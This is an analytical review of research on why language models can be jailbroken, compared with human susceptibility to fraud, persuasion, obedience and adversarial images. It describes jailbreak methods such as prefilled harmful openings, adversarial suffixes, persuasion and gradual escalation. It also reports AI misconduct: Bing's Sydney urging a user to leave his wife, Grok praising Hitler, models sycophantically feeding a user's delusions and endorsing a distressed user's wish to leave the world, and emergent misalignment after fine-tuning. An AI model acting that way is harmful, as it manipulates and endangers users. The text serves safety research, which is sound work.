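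The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the product is zero and the model passes its safety tests, even if the second probability is still close to one. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions along harmful replies and found that the two differed most over the first few tokens. The chat version of Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful reply were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first forty were.

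They think the usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example answers for training do not write replies that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. Later in training, developers reward or penalise replies that the model produces. By then the model almost always opens with a refusal, so it rarely gives the harmful replies whose penalties would teach it to stop halfway.

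A person who holds a value can notice that they have started doing something wrong and stop. The Llama 2 chat model often could not stop once it had begun a harmful reply, which counts against saying that it held the rule. But Qi and colleagues also showed that this was easy to reduce. They gave the model further training that included 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training cases the reply began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. When replies were started with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of adversarial suffixes also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark, although the new examples contained no such suffixes. This suggests that the training did more than fix one specific weakness.

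Later work also suggests that the shallowness comes from how developers train models, and that different training can change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged safety training with a standard method on three models. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the first 128 tokens of a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

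*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal state reflects the harm more clearly, but researchers can see this well only if they insert the markers that normally open the Assistant's turn. The signal is much weaker in the words of the reply itself. As with the letter counts, the network contained information that had little effect on what it wrote.

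Models can therefore hold the rule against harm to different degrees, and training can change the degree. The chat version of Llama 2 refused plain requests for harmful content, but it often failed to stop once it had begun a harmful answer. The retrained version was far more reliable at both refusing and stopping. Both versions seem to hold the rule to some degree, and it would be strange to say that it became the model's own only at the 256th training example.

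### When helping conflicts with avoiding harm

The LessWrong post blames jailbreaks on a badly learned rule. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, puts more of the blame on conflicts between rules. Many jailbreaks set an assistant's helpfulness against its aversion to harm. People often face such conflicts too. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. Most people can work out that preventing the accident matters more, even though the promise still counts.

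Millière argues that ordinary safety training strengthens separate dispositions without teaching the model to weigh them against each other. When a request activates two of them, its wording determines which one the model acts on. The model may then have a real disposition to avoid harm but act on a stronger disposition to help.

He considers the objection that models are only failing to see through absurd stories. He answers that models can readily say such a story is unlikely when asked directly. Some requests would also make helpfulness conflict with harmlessness even if every word of the story were true. This is a good reply to the claim that the Assistant is merely gullible, although the persuasion results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that gullibility explains a fair number of cases.

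People fall for similar tricks. A fraudster rings an office, claims to be a colleague locked out of his files an hour before a deadline, and asks for access. The employee wants to help but also has a duty to protect the data. Millière says that people tend to handle such conflicts badly when they are rushed, tired or upset, and better when they have time to think. He believes that people are far more resilient than models overall, and that officials trained to handle secrets are remarkably resilient.

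Millière's results from early 2025 were discouraging even for models that reason in writing before they answer, which have time to think and do not get tired. DeepSeek R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on one benchmark, but still failed to block 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques. Millière was more hopeful about a method that trains models to reason about the safety rules themselves, which OpenAI had applied to o1. R1 and o1 are old by now, but the finding about R1 still matters here because it resembles what Zhao and colleagues saw inside smaller models, where representing the harm did not stop the system from complying.

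Millière's comparison with people is less secure, because he does not report any experiment in which people and models faced the same attempts. The conditions usually favour people. An employee who gets a suspicious call from a supposed colleague can ring that colleague back, ask a manager, or remember that the same voice tried something similar last week. A chatbot usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so an attacker who fails can simply try again. Millière himself points out that repetition helps the attacker. If an attempt works once in a thousand times, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Fraudsters would also succeed much more often if employees forgot every failed call.

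### Persuasion and obedience

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model responds to seven principles of persuasion that work on people: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. One of the researchers is Robert Cialdini, the psychologist best known for describing these principles in people. The researchers used them to try to get GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user and to answer a question about a drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse.

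Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* describes how the researchers paired each persuasive message with a control message of similar length, tone and context, and ran every message 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in all. The model insulted the user in 67.4% of conversations with persuasion and 28.1% without it, and answered the drug question in 76.5% and 38.5%. Across both requests, Meincke and colleagues report compliance rates of 72.0% with persuasion and 33.3% without it. They call the behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour although the system is not human.

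The study shows that the same persuasion techniques work on people and this model. It is weaker evidence about the rule against serious harm. An insult that a user has asked for hurts hardly anyone, and the model had at most a weak rule against giving one, since it complied a third of the time without persuasion.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test more rigorously, with 126,000 conversations on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion still raised compliance, but according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, the effect was much weaker than in the earlier study.

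The most famous human comparison is Stanley Milgram's work on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake but presented as real. In the best-known version, most volunteers continued to the highest level, many in obvious distress. Jerry Burger published a partial replication in 2009 that stopped much earlier for ethical reasons, and found people nearly as willing to go on. Critics note that some of Milgram's volunteers doubted the shocks were real, so the results may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

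Milgram's rate of obedience shouldn't be compared directly with GPT-4o mini's 72%. Milgram counted people who each took part once, while Meincke and colleagues counted repeated replies from one model to a small set of messages, and their requests were far milder than a demand to hurt someone. But Milgram's experiment does bear on the argument in the LessWrong thread, where the example of a man who lets someone talk him into murder is meant to show that anyone who sees that an act is wrong and does it anyway lacks the value. Milgram's distressed volunteers apparently saw that what they were doing was wrong and did it anyway, yet few people would conclude that they had never held the rule against hurting others. They held it less firmly than they would have predicted. Anyone who accepts that description of the volunteers has to accept it for a model that gives way under similar pressure, or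 explain the difference.

Models and people may yield to authority for different reasons. Milgram's volunteers had a man in a lab coat in the room with them, and defying him was embarrassing. As far as anyone knows, a model has no embarrassment to avoid. It may yield to a claim of authority because it learned from human writing that people who hear such claims usually comply. In that case the model's weakness comes from the human one but works differently, so the human weakness is only a partial counterpart.

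### Which jailbreaks have no human counterpart?

Jailbreaks that use false stories resemble ordinary fraud, and those that use flattery or claims of authority resemble the persuasion techniques that Cialdini described in people. Gradual escalation works on people too. In Milgram's experiments, the shocks rose in small steps, so a volunteer who had just given one had little reason to refuse the next. Developers have good reason to worry about all these jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks cannot support the argument's second premise, because people fail in similar ways.

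Jailbreaks that change only the form of a request, such as by writing it as a data file, are better candidates for a failure that humans don't share. The closest human case may be euphemism. Officials sometimes approve something under a bland name that they would reject under a plain one. But a euphemism works partly because it helps people avoid thinking about something they already want to do. Writing a request as a data file wouldn't make a person more willing to help a poisoner.

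Disguised requests may succeed for either of two reasons. Millière suggests that a model can read and carry out an instruction in an unusual form but cannot recognise it there as something to refuse. That would be a gap in ability, though a strange one. Or the model may register the harm and comply because its refusals depend on how a request looks, as the LessWrong post claims. Zhao and colleagues' score could help distinguish these explanations, but they did not report results for translated or encoded requests. The closest case they reported is a meaningless suffix, which removed the refusal but left the recognition of harm almost unchanged. If translated requests gave the same result, the post's claim that models know the rule and break it would have much better support. If the score instead fell to the level of harmless requests, developers would need to improve how models recognise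 harm, and there would be less reason to doubt the models' values.

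## Are human brains immune to the meaningless inputs that derail models?

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters added to the end of a request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. A computer finds the string by search, and it usually looks like random scraps of words and punctuation. This seems the least human failure of all, because people usually give way to a false story or an authority, and the string contains neither. A pharmacist who won't help a poisoner won't change her mind because he adds some nonsense to the end of his question.

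### A fault in the author

Meaningless suffixes that change the Assistant's behaviour are hard to explain with the persona selection model, the theory that the Assistant is a character the language model writes. On that theory, a prompt changes the Assistant's behaviour by giving the language model evidence about who the Assistant is or what situation it is in. A jumble of word fragments is not evidence of either, and Marks and colleagues doubt that the language model treats it as a reason to expect the Assistant to comply.

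Marks and colleagues suggest that the meaningless string exploits a fault in the model. The string is found by searching for one that makes the reply open with agreement, and after such an opening the most plausible continuation is more agreement. On their account, the model is still portraying the Assistant but does it badly, so the character never chose to help. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by intoxicating the story's author.

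If suffixes work by corrupting the opening of a reply, a model that has learned to recover from bad openings should resist them better. Qi and colleagues' retrained version of Llama 2 did resist them better, although its retraining included no suffixes. Some suffixes still worked, perhaps because the recovery training was incomplete or because some strings work in another way.

The comparison with drink holds up less well. A drunk author would probably write everything badly, but a model given a suffix can still write a fluent and useful answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that its internal signal of harm stays almost intact. The damage is narrow, more as if someone had slipped a forged first line into the manuscript and a sober author had carried on from there.

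A rival explanation is that the string makes the model switch to another character who doesn't object to helping. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other personas, so they could measure whether a suffix moves the model along it. A large move away from the Assistant would favour this explanation, but if the model complied while its internal state still looked like the Assistant's, that would favour a fault in how the model writes the Assistant.

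### How small changes add up

Nobody has run a comparable search for strings that work on people, but researchers have done something similar with pictures. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and produces a score for each category, such as "cat". In a well-known example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a pattern too faint to see is added.

The reason such a faint pattern can matter is mostly arithmetic. Each pixel has a gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose someone may change every pixel by at most a small step. To raise the score as much as possible, they brighten the pixels with positive gradients and darken those with negative ones. As long as the score responds roughly in proportion to such small changes, the most it can shift is

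step × (sum of the sizes of all the gradients).

In an image of 10,000 pixels with an average gradient size of 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, shifts the score by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0 if every change pushes the score the same way. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. Coordinated changes therefore have about a hundred times the effect of random changes of the same size. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two categories, a shift of 1.0 can turn 62% confidence in the right answer into 38%.

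The advantage of coordinated changes over random ones grows with the square root of the number of values someone can change. A common format for colour images has 150,528 values, so coordinated changes are nearly 400 times as effective. Text comes in separate tokens, so nobody can alter a word by one per cent, but a search can still find a suffix whose many small influences push in the same direction.

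*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument that any classifier with very many inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on ordinary noisy images. People do make such mistakes, so by this argument they have adversarial examples too, though these may not be the same images that fool a network.

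Networks' near-proportional response is only one proposed explanation for adversarial images. Another is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer in the training pictures but mean nothing to people, which raises the separate question of whether networks use the same patterns in ordinary work. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied small colour pictures, each described by 3,072 numbers, and measured how many independent directions the pictures in a category vary in. Photographs of one kind of object varied in about 10 directions, while the images that a standard network confidently placed in the category varied in about 3,060.

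The images a network would call a cat spread in almost every direction, so some of them lie close to any picture, including any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, those whose categories spread in fewer directions were harder to fool, as this explanation predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the categories spread in far more directions than photographs do.

The comparison with people is not a direct one, because the figure of 10 describes photographs, and nobody has searched for every image that a person would accept as a cat. People still see a cat after any faint change to the pixels, and they recognise cats in sketches, so the human category must spread in many more directions than the photographs do. But the networks do differ from people, because they confidently accepted some images that look like plain noise to a person.

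### Pictures that mislead people

The first thorough test on people appeared in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). The researchers added a filter that imitated the blurring of the human eye to each of ten networks, then altered pictures so that the networks would misclassify them. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by flickering noise, and pressed a button to say whether they had seen, for instance, a cat or a dog. In the main test, the changes were up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which was large enough to notice on the screen but generally too small to mislead someone with time to look.

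Noise of any kind makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same pattern turned upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same, but the pattern no longer matched the picture. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues, reporting what appear to be the same data, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval), with a standardised effect size of 0.66, which psychologists would call medium to large. In another condition, with slightly larger changes, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the intended animal more often than chance.

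Elsayed and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why people with more time were generally not fooled. The brain has many connections that carry signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and these may correct the error. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures that researchers could not find using the networks in the study.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants looked at two differently altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one version, for example, they might choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels. People chose the answer the networks predicted more often than chance, by about 4 percentage points in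 one experiment and 6 in the other two.

With the smallest changes, people in the omelette experiment agreed with the prediction on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the changes agreed on 85.3%. The changes slightly influenced people's guesses when the picture gave them no other basis for choosing, but people rarely misidentified a single altered picture, even with the largest changes.

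These results suggest that the effect on people is real but slight. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect by changing the network that designed the pictures. They used networks trained on adversarial images to be harder to fool, which also resemble the visual system of monkeys and people more closely. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of up to 30 do not affect what people see.

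With changes of size 30 made using a robustly trained network, people no longer named the original animal in about 90% of their reports. When the researchers aimed the changes at one of nine categories, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using a standard network had almost no effect. The 119 participants normally saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but follow-up tests at 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results. On average, changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as to mislead a comparable robust network equally often.

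This is the main exception to the idea that such inputs affect people only slightly or for a moment. But the inputs may not be meaningless. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same kind of alteration to make the right answer easier to see, and describes the misleading features as "hallucinations" that the network and the viewer share. In one of its enhanced pictures, something like a whole extra antelope appears in the foreground. If an alteration draws a faint dog into a photograph of a fish, a person who reports a dog may be describing the picture accurately.

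*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives an informal example of the same thing. An audience saw two pictures altered to fool an unusually human-like network, and gave them the same wrong labels as the network had. So as networks' vision becomes more human-like, the inputs that fool them seem to become more like those that fool people.

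The closest visual match to a gibberish suffix is an image that looks meaningless to people but that a network labels with confidence. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess the network's label, even for images that look like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement depended heavily on which images and answers the experimenters offered, and that it fell almost to chance when they controlled for these factors. The difference between people and networks seems to hold here, since even someone who guesses "penguin" from a few colours and a short list of options has not mistaken static for a penguin.

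### Single neurons and rigged rewards

Researchers can study brains more directly in animals. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects. They built a model of how these sites responded, used it to design altered pictures, showed them to the monkey, and refined the model with the results over six days.

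The sites were about ten times less sensitive to the alterations than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robustly trained networks. The sites' measured sensitivity is also a minimum, because the researchers knew the networks exactly but had only an approximate model of the brain. One site normally responded weakly to pictures of dogs, but a change that people would barely notice made it respond to them as strongly as to the pictures it responded to most. Larger changes made the sites respond more strongly than they usually did to any natural category, at about 310 nerve impulses per second instead of 216.

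Guo and colleagues found it puzzling that primates see so reliably with such sensitive neurons. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that the monkey was presumably not fooled, and that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not. If the brain identifies a dog from the joint activity of many neurons, misleading one of them may not change what the monkey sees. They are right that the experiment does not show a monkey mistaking a dog for something else. Gaziv and colleagues' later results make it harder to assume that the whole system is always robust, though they tested people rather than monkeys and used larger changes to the images.

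Holding a value has more to do with choosing than with seeing. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports attempts to steer people's choices. In one of its three tasks, 157 people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. A computer program, designed to make people favour one square, decided in advance which square would give a reward on each turn. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make one rewarding more often. It learned to put the favoured square's rewards on turns when people would probably pick that square, and the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to pick it.

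People picked the favoured square on 70% of turns, where an equal split would be 50%. The effect is larger than most of those in the picture experiments, but it came from rigged rewards rather than a meaningless input like an adversarial suffix. On the evidence people saw, the favoured square gave better rewards, so preferring it was sensible.

### Flashing lights

Flashing lights and certain striped patterns are better examples of meaningless inputs that can overwhelm a human brain, and finding them takes no computer search. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, they can cause a seizure, in which large groups of neurons fire together abnormally. The condition affects roughly one person in 4,000 and is more common in children and teenagers.

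On 16 December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which red and blue flashes alternated about twelve times a second for several seconds. Nearly 700 people, most of them children, went to hospital. Many had seizures, including some who had never had one before, while others had headaches or felt sick. The flashes acted directly on the brain, without persuading or deceiving anyone, much as Marks and colleagues suppose a suffix acts on the model beneath the Assistant.

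So human brains are not immune to meaningless input, though only a small fraction of the millions of viewers fell ill. A seizure leaves a person unable to do much, whereas a jailbreak suffix leaves a model capable and gets it to do something it would otherwise refuse. In that respect, a seizure is more like a model's collapse into incoherent text than like a jailbreak.

### Nobody can search a person

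Comparisons between models and brains are limited because researchers can search models much more thoroughly for inputs that derail them. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can calculate every gradient at once and keep searching for as long as they can pay for the computing. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the usual methods need this kind of access and that nobody has such access to a brain.

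Suppose a person were exactly as sensitive as the classifier in the image example, and a researcher tried to measure the influence of a single pixel from the person's answers. Changing the pixel by one step would shift the score by 0.0001, which changes the chance of a given answer by at most 0.000025. Detecting so small a difference among the person's ordinary mistakes would take billions of trials. With the network, the researcher can compute the gradients for all 10,000 pixels in one calculation. A person could therefore have the same weakness without anyone finding it by trial and error.

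Researchers get around this by searching a model of the person instead. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their program against a network that imitated earlier participants' choices, because training it against people would have taken too long. How well this works depends on how good the imitation is. In the monkey experiment, the smallest alterations had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second, because the researchers' model of that animal had improved. Gaziv and colleagues got almost no effect on people with one kind of network and a very large effect with another.

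Earlier estimates of how well people resist such pictures therefore partly reflected how poor the available models of human vision were. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) goes further by tuning networks to particular people's responses and choosing pictures to sway each person. Tuning to a group improved the networks' predictions by only about 4%, and tuning to individuals by about 2%. Still, nobody knows how strongly pictures could sway a person if they were chosen using a complete model of that person's brain, which anyone with the file of a brain emulation would have.

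Everyday life does not settle the matter either. People encounter an enormous amount of noise, such as static and overheard scraps of foreign languages, without abandoning their principles. But ordinary noise is uncoordinated, and uncoordinated changes have little effect on networks too. For example, a string that nobody had optimised would probably have little effect on most models' refusals.

### What unequal access leaves unexplained

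Unequal access cannot explain the whole difference. Veerabadran and colleagues compared people with a network they had not used to design the altered pictures, and the network still followed the alterations on 85.3% of trials. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found using openly available models also worked on some commercial models whose weights they could not see. These attacks transfer partly because networks resemble one another more than any of them resembles a brain, which also means that one search can break many systems. No one has found a string or a faint pattern that disables the judgement of people in general.

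Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people are harder to fool with images than networks are. Networks learn from still photographs, while people see objects move and handle them. The networks in these studies also learned only to sort pictures into categories, and networks that learn several tasks at once are harder to fool. These reasons all concern what a system has learned to perceive. An image classifier has no values, yet it fails in much the same way as a language model given a meaningless suffix. So the vulnerability can arise without any fault in a system's values, and finding it in a language model is weak evidence that the model's values are missing or alien.

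Suffixes may still be relevant to whether a model holds values. If holding a value means being disposed to act on it even in unfamiliar situations, a model that drops its rule against harm after reading a short string holds that rule less securely than a model that resists. Similarly, we don't blame a man for what he does after someone has drugged his drink. But if anyone could produce the same effect by reading him a line of nonsense, we would hesitate to leave him in charge of a pharmacy, even if we didn't blame him for what he did.

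Such inputs also affect people differently from models. The known effects on people are a few more mistakes about a briefly shown picture, a slight bias in a guess, a preference for one of two squares, or a seizure. Even the 90% in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment concerned which animal people thought they saw after looking for less than a second. No input in these studies reversed a moral commitment, for example by getting someone who objects to poisoning to help poison somebody.

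None of these studies tried to make people help a poisoner, and an ethics committee would probably stop any that did. It would probably be harder than changing what people call an animal in a picture, because the decision usually takes longer than a glance, and a person can go back over it, notice that it makes no sense, or ask someone else. A milder experiment could test whether a momentary effect lasts that long. Researchers could use Gaziv and colleagues' method to alter the photographs in a task where people decide how to divide money between strangers, then give them a minute to reconsider. If the alterations still changed the decisions after that minute, people would look more like models than they do now.

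## What does it show that a model's character can change or collapse?

Language models can lose their usual character even when nobody has searched for a string that makes them do so. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to some users. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, ran on an OpenAI model. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for about two hours and asked about its hidden wishes. It told him it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened other users. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model, and for a time limited them to five turns.

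In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after the Hitler in a robotic suit in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI blamed a software change that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist.

Sydney's behaviour looks like persona drift, a gradual movement away from the Assistant persona. Grok's is closer to persona collapse, in which another character suddenly takes over, although instructions pushed it that way. Human writing is full of lovesick machines and Nazi villains, so the characters themselves were not very alien, but they were oddly easy to bring out.

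### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Neither company published measurements of its model's internal activity, but researchers can measure this in open models. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Every character answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity over each character's answers and looked for the direction in which the averages differed most.

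In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary Assistant was near the sober end. The researchers measured the difference between the Assistant and the characters directly by subtracting the average for all the characters from the average for the Assistant, and they called the result the Assistant Axis.

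They then pushed models along this axis by adding some of that direction to each model's internal activity as it wrote. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that a Chinese company had developed it. After a push away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical speech. Pushing base models towards the Assistant end also made them complete "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Much of the Assistant's character therefore seems to come from helpful people in the pre-training text.

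Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis by having other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved well away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved most when the user disclosed emotional distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature.

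A model that has moved away from the Assistant does not always behave badly. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon than after playing the angel. Across all the characters, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (between 0.39 and 0.52) with harmful answers to the next question. Answers were very rarely harmful when the model was near the Assistant.

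The researchers also tried to hold models in place. At several layers of the network, their software checks the model's position on the axis and corrects it if it has fallen below a threshold:

new activity = old activity + max(0, threshold − position) × axis direction.

If the position is already above the threshold, nothing changes. This method, called activation capping, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a villain, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

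### Conversations that feed delusions

Besides a lapse of attention or a drive to please, persona drift may explain why assistants encourage some users' delusions in long conversations.

In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were developing a new theory. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it was far from the Assistant end of the axis and answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama told an isolated and distressed user that it had never met anyone like them, and later endorsed their wish to leave the world behind.

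The researchers then replayed the same user messages with activation capping. Qwen stopped reinforcing the delusion and encouraged healthier behaviour, while Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The models could evidently still respond well at that point, so the length of the conversation had not removed the ability. The relatives' worry could also have served as a reminder, but without capping Qwen explained it away, which is hard to explain by a lapse of attention alone.

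Qwen may have been trying to please the user, but a character who sincerely believed in awakened machines would say much the same. Lu and colleagues describe the replies as sycophantic. Their evidence is a few staged conversations with mid-sized models that did not reason before answering. People feed delusions too, as when a friend shares someone's enthusiasm for a conspiracy theory, but the friend usually believed some of it already. Qwen began as a sceptic and switched to agreeing with the user within one conversation.

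### How ten sentences can change the odds

Some researchers explain such changes by treating a model as a mixture of characters. Before it reads anything, each character has some probability of being the one who speaks. Everything in the conversation then counts as evidence, and the rule for updating the odds between two characters is ordinary probability theory:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the text under one character ÷ its probability under the other).

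Suppose the odds of a hostile character against the Assistant start at one in a million, and each sentence of the conversation is four times as likely under the hostile character as under the Assistant. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. The hostile character's chance of speaking is 0.1% after five sentences, 6% after eight, and 94% after twelve. A steady build-up of evidence can therefore look like a sudden collapse from outside.

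Ordinary questions can also move a model back toward its usual character. Lu and colleagues used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a broker of inside information, then asked it ordinary questions, such as how an amateur investor should do research. After enough of these questions, Qwen's internal activity returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

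Real models do not seem to add up evidence as neatly as the simple mixture does, where a sentence from an hour ago counts as much as one from a moment ago. The content of the latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis, but it predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. But the latest message usually reflects the earlier conversation, so this result need not rule out the mixture picture.

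In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem based on the mixture picture, which a LessWrong commenter cited as proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions.

1. The model is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a starting weight α greater than zero, and a well-behaved one.
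2. However long the text, each further sentence typical of the bad component favours it over the good one by at least a fixed average amount, β, measured as the logarithm of the probability ratio.
3. The bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever it has just read.

Given these assumptions, for any small margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

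(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) ÷ β

sentences. With a starting weight of one in a million, a factor of four per sentence and a margin of 0.1, that comes to 13 sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only five more.

The theorem concerns the model's average score, so it does not show that every behaviour can be made certain. Suppose the bad component is mildly rude most of the time and threatens someone once in a hundred replies, for an average score of −0.2. The theorem guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average down to about −0.2, but not that any prompt makes it issue a threat every time. The paper's abstract refers more loosely to triggering any behaviour that has some probability, which may explain why the commenter thought every behaviour could be made certain. If training removed the bad component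 altogether, the theorem would not apply.

It is uncertain whether real models meet the theory's assumptions. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad component from a model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its sentences to prompt the original chat model. About three sentences were enough to make the original disagreeable too. According to the theory, changing the model's behavior in a back-and-forth conversation takes more text, because each polite refusal the model writes is evidence that the Assistant is speaking.

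### Bad code and bad character

Further training can change a model's character more lastingly than a conversation can. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for help with Python code with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and matched control training did not produce it.

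In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list started with robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once about three quarters of the examples were bad.

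The new character does not take over completely. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Most of the answers were therefore not misaligned, and 99% were coherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

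Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool splits a model's internal activity into many features (2.1 million in this case), each of which ideally stands for one concept. They picked out features that became more active after the bad training and tested which of them controlled the behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the badly trained models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

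The feature can also give early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed every test for misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text behind similar features in four open models and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

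Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so training can easily fit examples of bad advice by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits. The same mechanism would explain why the model trained on archaic bird names gave nineteenth-century answers, although there was nothing morally wrong with those names.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits less well. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to plainly harmful requests hardly changed. A thorough villain would presumably give harmful answers to both. Perhaps the training strengthened some of a villain's habits without installing the whole character.

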